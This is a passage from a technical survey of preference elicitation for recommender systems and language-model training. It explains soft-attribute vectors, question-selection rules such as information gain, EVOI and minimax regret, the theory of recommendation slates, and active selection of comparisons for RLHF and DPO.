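People may disagree about which of two films is funnier, or they may agree on that but differ on how funny a film must be to be called funny. In the example above, the dark comedy would count as funny for someone whose threshold is 0.2 but not for someone whose threshold is 0.5. The logistic classifier treats differences in threshold as random error.

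To avoid this, Göpfert and colleagues also trained CAVs on comparisons within each user's own tags. If a user tagged one film "funny" and another only "surreal", the training pushes the first film's "funny" score above the second's, so the user's threshold no longer matters. This raised accuracy on the MovieLens tags from 72.7% to 80.3%. A system could learn a user's threshold by asking "do you consider this film violent?" about a few well-chosen films, but the researchers left this for later work.

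People may also use the same word for different qualities. If one person uses "funny" to mean slapstick and another uses it to mean dry political satire, they will order the same films differently. Göpfert and colleagues therefore divide users into groups and fit a separate CAV to each group's tags. They move each user to the group whose CAV best fits that user's tags, refit the CAVs, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They start with one meaning and add another only if it improves accuracy enough.

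To test this on data with a known answer, they merged the MovieLens tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single tag, "funny", so that each user used it in only one of the three senses. A single CAV ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, and separate CAVs for groups of users ordered 87.4% correctly. Some of this improvement comes from extra flexibility, because grouping users also raised accuracy on the meaningless odd-year tag from 50.5% to 59.3%, but the gain for "funny" was nearly twice as large.

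They also used the sorted films from Balog and colleagues. CAVs trained on some workers' comparisons and tested on others' scored 0.523 with one meaning per word and 0.667 with several, compared with 0.485 for the earlier method. The procedure found about four meanings per attribute. The 0.667 is probably too high, because each test worker's meaning was probably chosen using the same answers the CAV was scored on. Göpfert and colleagues did this in a related test with CAVs trained on tags, and here the test workers were new to the model, so their meanings could only be inferred from their own answers. A real system would have to work out a new user's meaning before making any predictions.

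Subjectivity is hard to measure, as the tag "funny" shows. CAVs predicted "funny" less accurately than "sci-fi" (77.5% against 90.5%), which Göpfert and colleagues took as a sign that people disagree more about it. Yet the workers who sorted films agreed about "funny" almost as much as about "scary". People may differ mainly in when they bother to add the tag, which would make it hard to predict even if they largely agree on which films are funnier.

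HICUP Lab's *HICUP @ RecSys 2025* (2025) describes a conference poster in which Arsen Matej Golubovikj favours each person's own view of an item's subjective features over values averaged across people.

### Putting soft attributes into questions

Göpfert and colleagues use CAVs to interpret comments that users volunteer. Biyik and colleagues use the same CAVs to let the system ask questions, and they compare three kinds of query. An item query asks the user to pick a favourite from a slate of films. An attribute query asks whether the user would prefer something more or less thought-provoking, for example, than the films on the slate. A combined query asks for a favourite and then whether the user wants something more or less thought-provoking than that film.

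The item query uses the logit formula for slates. The attribute query needs a new response model because the user is comparing the slate with a film that isn't on the screen. Biyik and colleagues assume this is the user's ideal film, which need not exist, since users don't know the whole catalogue. It matches the user's tastes exactly, but its embedding can be no longer than the longest one in the catalogue. Without this limit, the ideal film could be infinitely funny, frightening and thought-provoking at once.

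The probability that the user answers "more" is then

$$P(\text{more})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\bar s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $t$ is the ideal film's score on the attribute, $\bar s$ is the slate's average score, and $\sigma$ is the noise in the user's answers. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the ideal film scores 0.9, the slate averages 0.7 and the noise is 0.25, the gap is 0.8 times the noise and the user says "more" 79% of the time.

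The average score doesn't show how much the films in a slate differ. A slate with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 also averages 0.7, but one of its films already matches the user's ideal. Biyik and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which applies the formula to each film separately and averages the probabilities. For this slate it gives 74%.

For a combined query, the system multiplies the probability that the user picks an item by the probability that they then ask for more. Suppose the user has a 40% chance of picking a film that scores 0.8. The gap to the ideal is only 0.1, so the chance that the user then asks for more is 66%, and the chance of both answers is 0.40 × 0.66, or 26%.

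All this assumes that the system knows what the word means. A CAV built from a handful of inconsistent tags may point in the wrong direction, so Biyik and colleagues replace the single direction with a probability distribution over possible directions. They calculate the chance of each answer by averaging over that distribution. If the resulting doubt about the gap also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $s$, the formula becomes

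$$P(\text{more})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\bar s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)$$

If doubt about the word doubles the total spread in the example from 0.25 to 0.5, the chance of "more" falls from 79% to 66%.

The system therefore learns less from the answer. Suppose it gives equal probability to the user's ideal film scoring 0.9 or 0.5, and the slate averages 0.7. With a well-understood word, the answer "more" raises the probability of 0.9 from 50% to 79%. With a poorly understood word, the same answer raises it only to 66%. A system that ignored this difference would become confident too quickly.

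### How well the queries worked

Biyik and colleagues tested these methods on MovieLens data with 16 simulated users. They built each simulated user from the embedding of a real person who had rated at least 50 films, and treated that embedding as the person's true taste. The system started with only the average taste of all users and showed five films at a time. The researchers scored the resulting recommendations with NDCG, a standard ranking measure that gives most weight to the top of the list.

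Combined queries produced an NDCG 10% to 20% higher than item queries did. Attribute queries did worst. The researchers suggest that picking a film reveals preferences that have no tag, which a question about one attribute can't do. In a separate simulation with only five attributes, attribute queries did about as well as the others at first but soon stopped helping. The advantage of combined queries comes partly from asking the user two things at once. The comparison does not show that they would still do best if every method had the same number of answers or the same amount of the user's time.

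Modelling uncertainty about what words mean also improved NDCG by up to 10% to 20% over treating each CAV as exact. But the researchers chose how uncertain each attribute's meaning was, drew the simulated user's actual meaning from the corresponding distribution, and gave the system the same distribution. A real service would have to estimate how uncertain each CAV is, and a poor estimate could reduce the gain.

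They chose queries by combining expected value of information (EVOI) with the quality of the films on the slate, because a user might want to watch one of them straight away. In an earlier test with synthetic data, giving some weight to slate quality improved the films shown during questioning and had little effect on what the system learned.

Random queries did fairly well. In the five-attribute simulation, they beat two methods that chose the films one at a time to save computation, but did worse than methods that optimised the films and the attribute together. Biyik and colleagues offer two explanations. A random slate is varied, which helps when the system knows almost nothing about the user. There are also so many possible slates that their search methods may not have found much better ones. They suggest that switching between random and optimised queries might be the most practical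 approach.

Simulated users answered all of these questions. Their answers followed the same response formulas that the system used to interpret them, and every user meant the same thing by each word, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

### Scores from language models

A CAV depends on ratings, so it can't score a film that nobody has rated yet. A language model can judge a film from its reviews or from what it learned in training. An early paper on this approach, *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (2024), used models such as Llama 2 to compare films and books on qualities including "scary" and "funny", and combined the comparisons into rankings. Some errors in its food rankings had an obvious pattern, such as placing sweet drinks and pastries too high for saltiness. The largest errors for "scary" and "funny" showed no clear pattern,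 which makes them harder to correct.

*Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) instead represents each quality by the embedding of a prototype, an ideal example of it. The paper tests this against human ratings of how strongly 38 adjectives apply to films and 32 to books. Because these ratings are averages, they can show whether a model matches the typical opinion, but not whether it matches a particular user's.

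*Profiling What Matters* (2026) presents CAIRO, a system in which a language model reads an item's reviews and factual details and proposes several subjective traits, instead of starting from a fixed list of words. For one video game, these included "Character-driven Engagement" and "Long-term Loyalty", the second describing the game's appeal to long-time fans of the series. Several traits can cover the different reasons people like the same game. The model's inferences may not match what users care about, so the paper adds a step to refine them.

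### Letting users define the attribute

Users can't inspect a CAV to see how it defines "funny". *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova et al., 2026) objects to this lack of transparency and presents Attrify, a system in which users build the definitions themselves for collections of text. A teacher might say that a good essay should "take a clear stance". Attrify prompts the teacher to clarify this and proposes a short program to measure it, such as one that looks for a thesis-like sentence in the first paragraph. The teacher can accept, reject or refine the proposal and see the score it gives each essay. Attrify defines qualities that preference elicitation could use, but it does not elicit how much the teacher values a clear stance.

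To judge whether a description is too vague to turn into a program, Attrify estimates its softness, which Holter and colleagues define as the range of valid interpretations it allows. This differs from the agreement score of Balog and colleagues, which measures whether people rank the same films differently. A language model writes ten ways someone could apply the description to an essay, and a program measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, Attrify asks for clarification before proposing anything. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a program and then asks a further question. At 30 or below, it proposes a program and invites the user to suggest something else.

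A preliminary study with 62 people supported the definition. Some participants wrote their interpretations of descriptions of school essays, and others rated how soft those descriptions were. Descriptions with a greater number of distinct interpretations were rated softer, with a correlation of 0.73. The automatic estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with people's average ratings. However, individuals often disagreed about how soft a description was. The two researchers who grouped the interpretations found similar numbers of groups but largely disagreed about which interpretations meant the same thing.

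In the main study, 32 people spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with an ordinary language-model chat that generated the same kinds of programs but did so at every step. Their ratings of the two systems did not differ significantly on how well they could express what they meant, how much control they had or how much effort it took. Sixteen preferred the ordinary chat, 12 preferred Attrify, and four had no preference. Most of those with a preference chose whichever system they had used second, so these preferences are weak evidence that either system is better.

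Participants accepted 88% of Attrify's proposals and 91% of the chat's, but many of the programs were crude. Holter and colleagues ran them on 200 essays and found that 63% relied on fixed word lists and another 26% on surface statistics. Of all the programs, 38% gave over half the essays a score of zero. Participants apparently approved descriptions that sounded right without checking what the programs measured.

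Clarifying questions often failed to make descriptions less soft. The estimated softness rose after 46% of the answers and fell after 48%. One participant first asked for "strong reasoning", then for empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and good integration of the findings. Each addition clarified what the participant meant but also raised new questions about how to measure it, and the softness score rose from 39 to 62. Attrify kept asking another participant how to tell that an essay was good, and the participant complained of the system's "fundamental absence of taste".

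## Choosing the next question

Once a designer has settled on a kind of question, the system still has to choose which one to ask. A film service with 10,000 titles could ask a user to compare almost 50 million pairs. The system uses a selection rule to score each possible question based on its current belief. It asks the question with the best score, updates its belief from the answer, and scores the questions again.

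### Uncertainty about the answer

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Its score is the entropy of the answer $r$:

$$H(r)=-\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$$

A question with two possible answers scores at most 1 bit, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. In the film example, the predicted probabilities are 58% for "funnier" and 42% for "tenser", so "funnier or tenser?" scores 0.98 bits. The rule takes little computation because it needs only the predicted probability of each answer.

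This rule has two weaknesses. An answer can be unpredictable because the user is guessing, and, as Bose and colleagues point out, the rule ignores correlations between preferences. Suppose an assistant serves equal numbers of novices and experts. Half of each group like emoji, while 90% of novices and 30% of experts want worked examples. The emoji question scores 1 bit and the worked-examples question 0.97, so the assistant would ask about emoji, even though only the answer about worked examples would help it tell novices from experts.

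### Information gain

Information gain corrects both faults. The previous formula for it subtracted the user's own hesitation from the uncertainty about the answer. An equivalent form measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the user, written here as $z$:

$$I(r;z)=H(z)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(z\mid r)\big]$$

If $z$ is the user's group, the emoji question gains 0 bits and the worked-examples question gains 0.30.

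Bose and colleagues use this rule to follow up on what a user has just said. In one of their examples, before explaining why someone might walk to work, an assistant asks how much the user wants a conversational tone. If a simulated user answers 5 out of 5, the assistant next asks about humour, but if the answer is 1, it asks about formal definitions, because people who dislike a chatty tone tend to want them.

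The choice of $z$ strongly affects which question is asked. In one of Bose and colleagues' two models, the score adds up how much an answer reduces uncertainty about every *other* preference, so a preference unrelated to the rest scores zero, however strongly some users hold it. Uncertainty sampling would still ask about it. For each dataset, Bose and colleagues used whichever of the two rules did better on validation data.

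### Expected value of information

Neither score depends on what the system will recommend. The expected value of information (EVOI) does:

$$\text{EVOI}(q)=\sum_r P(r)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid r]\;-\;\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)]$$

The first term is the expected utility of the best recommendation after each possible answer, averaged according to how likely each answer is. The last term is the expected utility of the best recommendation without asking the question. In the film example, that recommendation is the comedy-thriller, with an expected utility of 7.

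If the user answers "funnier", the service recommends the comedy, which is then worth 9.45 on average. If the user answers "tenser", it recommends the thriller, worth 8.86. The average is 0.58 × 9.45 + 0.42 × 8.86 = 9.20, so the question has an EVOI of 2.20.

Suppose the service could ask whether the user prefers films in colour or black and white. Half of users prefer each, everyone answers correctly, and all three available films are in colour. A preference for black and white would lower the utility of all three films equally, so the answer cannot change which one is best.

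| Question | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Information gain (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier or tenser? | 0.98 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| Comedy or comedy-thriller? | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Colour or black and white? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The colour question is the most informative of the three but is useless for tonight's choice. EVOI is zero whenever the same item would remain best after every possible answer, so a system can learn about a person without making a better decision for them.

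A question that yields little information can also greatly improve a recommendation. Suppose a recipe assistant can suggest a peanut dish, with utility 10 for most people and −100 for the one in twenty who are allergic, or a plain dish with utility 4 for everyone. Without asking about allergies, it would suggest the peanut dish, whose expected utility is 4.5. Asking gains only 0.29 bits, because the answer is nearly always no, but it raises expected utility to 9.7.

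This favours EVOI when the decision the system has to make is known. In the five-attribute simulation by Biyik and colleagues, EVOI produced better recommendations than information gain or uncertainty sampling at every stage of questioning. As before, the simulated users answered according to the system's own response model.

Information gain has advantages when the decision is less clearly defined. The colour question would become useful if the service added black-and-white films next week. An assistant building a profile for many kinds of reply may not be able to list the replies in advance, let alone assign each a utility. EVOI also depends on the system's estimates of utility, so an assistant that badly underestimated the harm of an allergic reaction would undervalue the question about peanuts.

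A designer can also focus questions on the decision without calculating EVOI. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) presents ALEC, a method for finding the best of several options. ALEC re-ranks the options after every answer and asks about the highest-placed pair that the user has not yet compared, trying first against second, then first against third, and so on. Most questions therefore concern options that might be the best. The paper compares ALEC with random questions and with a design that tries to estimate every option's value accurately.

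### Choosing without probabilities

All of these rules need a probability for each answer. Minimax regret needs only a set $W$ of utility functions that the user might have. The regret of recommending item $x$ to a user with utility function $w$ is the utility lost by not recommending that user's favourite:

$$R(x,w)=\max_y u(y,w)-u(x,w)$$

The system recommends the item whose largest regret over $W$ is smallest, which in the film example is the comedy-thriller, at 3.

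To score a question, the system takes each possible answer, discards the utility functions that the answer rules out, and recalculates the smallest maximum regret. The score is the worst result over the possible answers:

$$\text{WR}(q)=\max_r\,\min_x\,\max_{w\in W_r}R(x,w)$$

Here $W_r$ is what remains of $W$ after answer $r$, and a lower score is better. If users never answer incorrectly, "funnier or tenser?" reduces maximum regret from 3 to 0 whichever answer they give, while the colour question leaves it at 3. Under minimax regret, as under EVOI, information has no value if it does not affect the decision.

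Scoring every question this way is slow. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a shortcut called the current-solution strategy. The system takes the item it would recommend now, finds the alternative that could cause the most regret, and asks the user to compare the two. Here it would ask the user to compare the comedy-thriller with either the comedy or the thriller, since either could cause a regret of 3. The shortcut isn't guaranteed to reduce regret by any particular amount, but it works well in practice.

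Minimax regret can prove that a recommendation is good, but the proof takes extra questions. If maximum regret falls to zero, no utility function still in the set would make another item better. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated people choosing among 187 student rentals, with questions that showed three homes at a time. The system needed about 35 questions on average to bring maximum regret to zero, but the simulated users' actual regret reached zero after about 25, so the last ten only confirmed that the system had already found the best home.

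The proof fails if the user makes a mistake. If a humour-seeker accidentally answers "tenser", the service removes humour-seekers from the set and recommends the thriller. The calculated regret is zero, but the real regret is 8. Minimax regret also ignores how common each kind of user is. If 99% of users wanted humour, the service would still recommend the comedy-thriller, although the comedy would be worth 9.92 on average.

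### When the best slate to show is the best slate to ask about

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under some response models, a system can use the same slate to recommend and to ask, even though good recommendations rely on what the system already knows and good questions explore what it doesn't.

The theorem compares two ways of valuing a slate $S$. As a recommendation, its value is the expected utility of whatever the user picks:

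$$V_{\text{show}}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ picked})\;\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid x\text{ picked}]$$

As a question, its value is the expected utility of the best item the system could recommend after learning the user's pick:

$$V_{\text{ask}}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ picked})\;\max_y\mathbb{E}[u(y)\mid x\text{ picked}]$$

EVOI is $V_{\text{ask}}$ minus the utility available without asking. That utility is the same for every slate, so the slate with the highest $V_{\text{ask}}$ also has the highest EVOI.

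If users always pick their favourite, the possible pairs of films have these values:

| Slate | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy and thriller | 10 | 10 |
| Comedy and comedy-thriller | 8.8 | 10 |
| Thriller and comedy-thriller | 8.2 | 10 |

All three pairs are perfect questions, because any choice reveals what the user wants, but only the first is also the best recommendation. The theorem guarantees that the best slate to show is always among the best slates to ask about, but not that every good question makes a good recommendation.

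A slate is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the system could simply give the user the item they picked. For any slate, the items the system would recommend after each possible pick can be put together to form a new slate. A user who chooses from the new slate does at least as well as if the system had chosen for them, because the system's choice is on the slate and they know their own favourite. The new slate, used as a recommendation, is therefore worth at least as much as the old slate used as a question, so no question can be worth more than the best slate of recommendations.

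In the film example, suppose the first slate is the comedy and the comedy-thriller. A user who picks the comedy should be recommended the comedy, and one who picks the comedy-thriller should be recommended the thriller. Those two recommendations form the new slate, which is the best pair.

The items with the highest individual scores often don't make the best slate. The two films with the highest expected utility are the comedy-thriller (7) and the comedy (6.8), but together they are worth only 8.8. The thriller has the lowest expected utility but still belongs on the slate because it suits the users whom the comedy doesn't. The items on a slate should therefore differ in which likely users they suit, and differences in their attributes are useful only as far as they help with this.

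The theorem also implies that when users answer without error, no question about imaginary items is better than the best question about real ones. Behavioural researchers often object to hypothetical choices, and a system that asks people to pick from slates can therefore avoid them without asking worse questions.

### How far the theorem survives mistakes

The theorem still holds if users make mistakes at a constant rate, provided the system can show fewer than the maximum number of items. Each extra item gives the user another way to choose wrongly, so a smaller slate may be better.

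Under the logistic model, the best slate to show may not be the best question, but its value as a question is close to the maximum. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that for a slate of $k$ items the loss is at most

$$\Delta_k=\tau\,L\!\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the noise parameter and $L$ is the Lambert function, defined by $L(z)\,e^{L(z)}=z$. The bound is 0.28τ for two items, 0.46τ for three and about 1.1τ for ten.

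Users' mistakes cause limited loss because they mostly happen between items of nearly equal utility. For two items, the expected loss is greatest when their utilities differ by about 1.28τ, and users then choose the worse item about 22% of the time.

With τ at 3.64, as in the film example, the bound for a pair is about 1.01, but the actual loss is zero. The comedy and the thriller are still the best pair for both purposes, and are worth 9.20 either way.

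Viappiani and Boutilier also give an example where the best pair to recommend is not the best question. It has five items with utilities between 0 and 1, and noise so high that τ is 1. The best pair to recommend has an EVOI of 0.005, while the best question has an EVOI of 0.020. That question uses the two items whose difference in utility depends most on the user's tastes, so the answer depends least on chance. The loss of 0.015 is well within the bound of 0.28, but the recommended pair provides only a quarter of the best question's value. With a bound this large, the guarantee would permit even a question with no value. It is useful when noise is small compared with the differences in utility.

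### Showing good items while learning

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier) gives its result in the subtitle, "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" This is right for choices from a slate under the conditions above. The theorem does not cover questions about a soft attribute, where the user chooses between "more" and "less". It is also limited to one question ahead, so a slate that is worse now could still lead to better questions later.

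Biyik and colleagues, whose questions combine slates with attributes, therefore use a weighted score:

$$\text{score}(q)=\lambda\,\text{IG}(q)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{RQ}(q)$$

IG measures what the system would learn, and can be EVOI or one of the information scores. RQ measures the slate's quality as the sum of its items' expected utilities. In simulations by Biyik and colleagues, a constant λ of about 0.5 was enough, because IG shrinks by itself as the system learns. They had expected that a system should start with a high λ and lower it over time.

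However, Viappiani and Boutilier point out that adding up expected utilities treats users as if they picked from the slate at random. In the film example, the expected utilities total 13.8 for the comedy and comedy-thriller, and 12 for the comedy and thriller. With λ at 0.5 and EVOI as the first term, the first pair scores 7.35 and the second 7.10, so the rule would choose the first pair even though it is worse both as a question and as a recommendation. Using $V_{\text{show}}$ for the second term would avoid this, because it counts the item the user is likely to pick.

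### Looking more than one question ahead

An ideal system would choose each question with the rest of the conversation in mind, but there are too many possible conversations for this to be practical. With 20 possible questions and time for five, there are almost 1.9 million ways to choose and order the questions. If each question has two answers, there are about 60 million possible conversations. Real questions have more answers, and a catalogue of films provides far more than 20 questions. The best third question may also depend on the first two answers, so the system has to plan for every sequence of answers.

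Another approach uses reinforcement learning to find a good sequence of questions by trial and error. Bose and colleagues argue that this requires an amount of training data that grows exponentially with the number of questions. The learner receives one score at the end of each conversation and has to infer which questions contributed to it. Their alternative uses complete profiles of other users to learn how preferences are correlated, and each recorded preference provides a separate training signal. The amount of data needed then does not depend on the length of the conversation.

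The argument is strongest for a learner that treats every conversation as unrelated. A learner that recognised similar conversations could need much less data. But the problem did appear in the experiments, where, on mathematics tasks, a language model trained by reinforcement learning ended up asking every simulated user the same questions.

Most systems therefore look only one question ahead, which researchers call a myopic approach. Its main weakness is that it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. In Boutilier's ring example, every single question had an EVOI of zero, although two answers together would have improved the decision. A system using information gain would have kept asking, because each answer still narrowed down the possibilities. Ignoring the decision helps in this case, but it would also lead the system to ask about black-and-white films even when the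 answer wouldn't change the recommendation.

High noise causes a similar problem. In the five-item example with τ at 1, five of the ten possible pairs have an EVOI of zero because one unreliable answer cannot change the recommendation, although several might.

Even without noise in the answers, the best single question to ask next is not always part of the best sequence of questions. Viappiani and Boutilier tested minimax regret on an artificial catalogue of 81 items. The exact one-step rule did well for about 20 questions, then fell behind an approximation that needed less computation. They suspect that many slates had tied scores and that the exact rule had no means of selecting the more informative ones.

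### How systems calculate the scores

Calculating EVOI can be slow, even when looking only one step ahead. The 187 student rentals make more than a million different slates of three. For each slate, the system has to consider three possible picks, update its belief for each one, and find the best of the 187 rentals under each new belief. The theorem lets the system skip the last step and look for the best slate to recommend instead. This makes the search 187 times smaller, but the system still has more than a million slates to check.

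Integrals over possible users rarely have an exact solution, so systems approximate the belief with a sample of perhaps a few thousand possible users and average over them. After an answer, they weight each sampled user by the probability that such a user would have given that answer. After several answers, a few sampled users may carry nearly all the weight, so the system draws a new sample. If utility is a weighted sum of an item's features, the system can average the sampled users' feature weights once and use that average to score every item.

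A greedy method avoids checking every slate by adding one item at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the slate. When users make no mistakes, the result is worth at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63% for slates of any size. These percentages apply to total utility, and the gain from asking may be a small part of that. In the film example, the greedy method starts with the comedy-thriller and adds the comedy, for a value of 8.8, while the best pair is worth 10. The guarantee ensures only 7.5, and the service could get 7 without asking.

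Viappiani and Boutilier's "query iteration", a method taken from the proof of their theorem, replaces each item on a slate with the best recommendation for users who would pick it, and repeats this until the slate stops changing. One round turns the greedy result into the comedy and the thriller. The method can get stuck on a poor starting slate. For example, a slate containing only the comedy-thriller never changes, because users have only one item to pick. Starting with the favourites of several users sampled from the belief avoids this.

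Biyik and colleagues compare some other methods:

- Random search generates a batch of questions, such as 100, scores them all and asks the best one.
- Thompson sampling draws a possible user from the belief, puts that user's favourite item on the slate, and repeats until the slate is full.
- Gradient methods treat items as points that can move freely through the space of embeddings. They adjust the points to raise the score, then replace each one with the nearest real item.

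In one five-attribute simulation, random search and gradient methods improved the ranking of recommendations by 10% to 15% over Thompson sampling and a greedy method, but took more computation. Random search is a reasonable place to start because it works with any score and needs no derivatives.

### When adaptive questions beat random ones

If the system's model is right and there is time for only one question, the question with the highest EVOI is at least as good as a random one, because the highest score cannot be lower than the average. Over a series of questions, choosing the highest EVOI each time can do worse than choosing at random, as the ring example shows. A perfect plan for the whole series would do at least as well as random questions, because ignoring the answers is always an option, but systems can seldom calculate such a plan.

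In some cases the advantage is provably very large. Suppose a film service wants to know the longest film a user would sit through, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 180 minutes. It asks questions like "would you watch a two-hour film?" and the user always answers correctly. If each question splits the remaining range in half, ten questions narrow it to about seven seconds. Ten questions about random lengths leave a range of 20 minutes on average. After $n$ questions, the adaptive method leaves $1/2^n$ of the original range, while the random method leaves an average of $2/(n+2)$. The difference is so large because one question can always halve the possibilities and the answer is never wrong, but questions about taste seldom meet either condition.

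Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, study surveys that estimate what share of a population would choose each of several products. Each question lists some of the products, and the respondent picks one. To choose a question, Fukuda and Inoue sort the possible questions by length, divide them into blocks, score one question from each block, and then search mainly in the block that looked best. Their theorem gives the probability that this search finds the highest-scoring question, assuming that the scores follow a particular bell-like distribution. In their tests, the search found that question more often than random search did. These results concern how quickly a computer finds the highest-scoring question, and do not prove that asking it will teach the system more than asking random questions.

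They also derive a limit on how accurate any such survey can be. For $n$ products and $T$ questions, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{4(n-1)T/\varepsilon^2+I_0}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest share that any product can have and $I_0$ measures how much information the prior contains. The limit applies however the system chooses its questions, so it cannot separate adaptive questions from random ones. It is also very loose. With seven products and 100 questions, it can be no higher than about 0.0003, and the best method in their simulation had an error almost 40 times larger.

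That simulation gives reason for caution about information gain. It represented the belief with 2,000 sampled sets of shares, using a particle filter, which reweights and redraws the sample after each answer. Because some simulated respondents skipped questions, Fukuda and Inoue tested multiplying information gain by the estimated probability of getting an answer. The system learned this probability separately for each question length.

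| Way of choosing questions | Squared error after 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.01304 |
| Information gain | 0.01519 |
| Information gain × chance of an answer, checking every question | 0.01192 |
| Information gain × chance of an answer, faster search | 0.01171 |

Plain information gain did worse than random questions. It ignores how often people won't answer, so it can favour questions that would be very informative but often go unanswered. Accounting for this reduced the error to about 10% below that of random questions. The paper gives only one final error for each method, and the faster search finished slightly ahead of the full search it approximates, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The faster search also saved little time on this small problem, taking 2.28 seconds instead of 2.76.

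Adaptive questions had a modest advantage for AI assistants as well. In simulations by Bose and colleagues, five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones. Learning how preferences are correlated mattered much more. Without those correlations, the system performed about as well as if it had assumed everyone shared the average user's preferences, no matter how many questions it asked.

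## Choosing which comparisons to collect when training a language model

Developers usually collect preferences from many raters before an assistant can question a user. They show the raters two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the language model on the choices.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any reply to any prompt a number, so that replies people chose tend to score higher than replies they rejected. This stage uses the logistic response model from earlier, with the noise fixed at 1. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, write the goal of the second stage as

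$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model $\pi$ moves away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It reads a reward off the language model's own probabilities:

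$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A reply has a high implicit reward if the trained model is more likely to write it than the starting model was. Training adjusts the language model until these implicit rewards predict people's choices, again through the logistic formula. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as more stable than RLHF and as needing less computation, which explains much of its popularity.

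Both methods need comparisons, but there are too many possible pairs to collect them all. For example, 200,000 prompts with 16 replies each give 24 million pairs. The developer has to choose which prompts to use and which two replies to each prompt a rater should compare.

### Why disagreement matters more than a tie

Uncertainty sampling selects the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. But a single model can predict 50% either because the replies are equally good or because it was trained on too few similar pairs to tell them apart, and the prediction alone doesn't show which.

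Training several reward models from different random starting points helps to separate the cases. Such a group, called an ensemble, tends to agree on pairs that resemble the training data and to disagree where the data leave room for doubt. The table gives the predicted chance that raters will choose the first reply, with each of three models equally likely to be right:

| Three models' predictions | Average | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
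|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 50%, 90%, 99% | 80% | 0.73 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the answer would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty if the first or last model were right, and 1 bit if the middle one were. That averages 0.65 bits, so the answer provides 0.35 bits about which model to believe. In the first row, the answer provides no information about which model to believe, because all three predict a tie. The third pair is a better question than the first, even though it doesn't look close.

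Selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement can miss mistakes that all the members share. The members agree on a pair that would expose such a mistake, so the pair isn't selected.

Researchers have used model uncertainty to choose comparisons since the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people to compare pairs of short clips of the agents' behavior. They chose the pairs on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models varied most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

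Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found a much clearer benefit with language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They compared several rules for choosing pairs with the usual practice of having people judge whatever pair the language model produces. One rule, "infomax", picked the pair expected to reveal the most. Double Thompson sampling, which chooses both responses by Thompson sampling over possible reward functions instead of possible users, performed best and reached high performance with far fewer queries. However, only the reward model was trained on the choices, and the language model stayed fixed. In the same year, Muldrew and colleagues adapted active selection to DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*.

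### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reported a much larger saving. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways:

- **Offline:** collect every choice on replies from the starting model, then train the reward model, then the language model.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, retrain both models and collect the next choices on replies from the new language model.
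- **Online:** update both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt the language model writes 16 replies, and the judge compares two of them at random.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but have the judge compare the two replies on which an ensemble's predictions vary most.

The ensemble's 100 members add well under 5% to the size of the reward model because they are small networks on top of one shared large network.

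For a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the ensemble varied least on the pair of replies "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." It varied most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A judge's choice in the second pair teaches the reward model something about correct answers, while a choice in the first could teach it only about wording.

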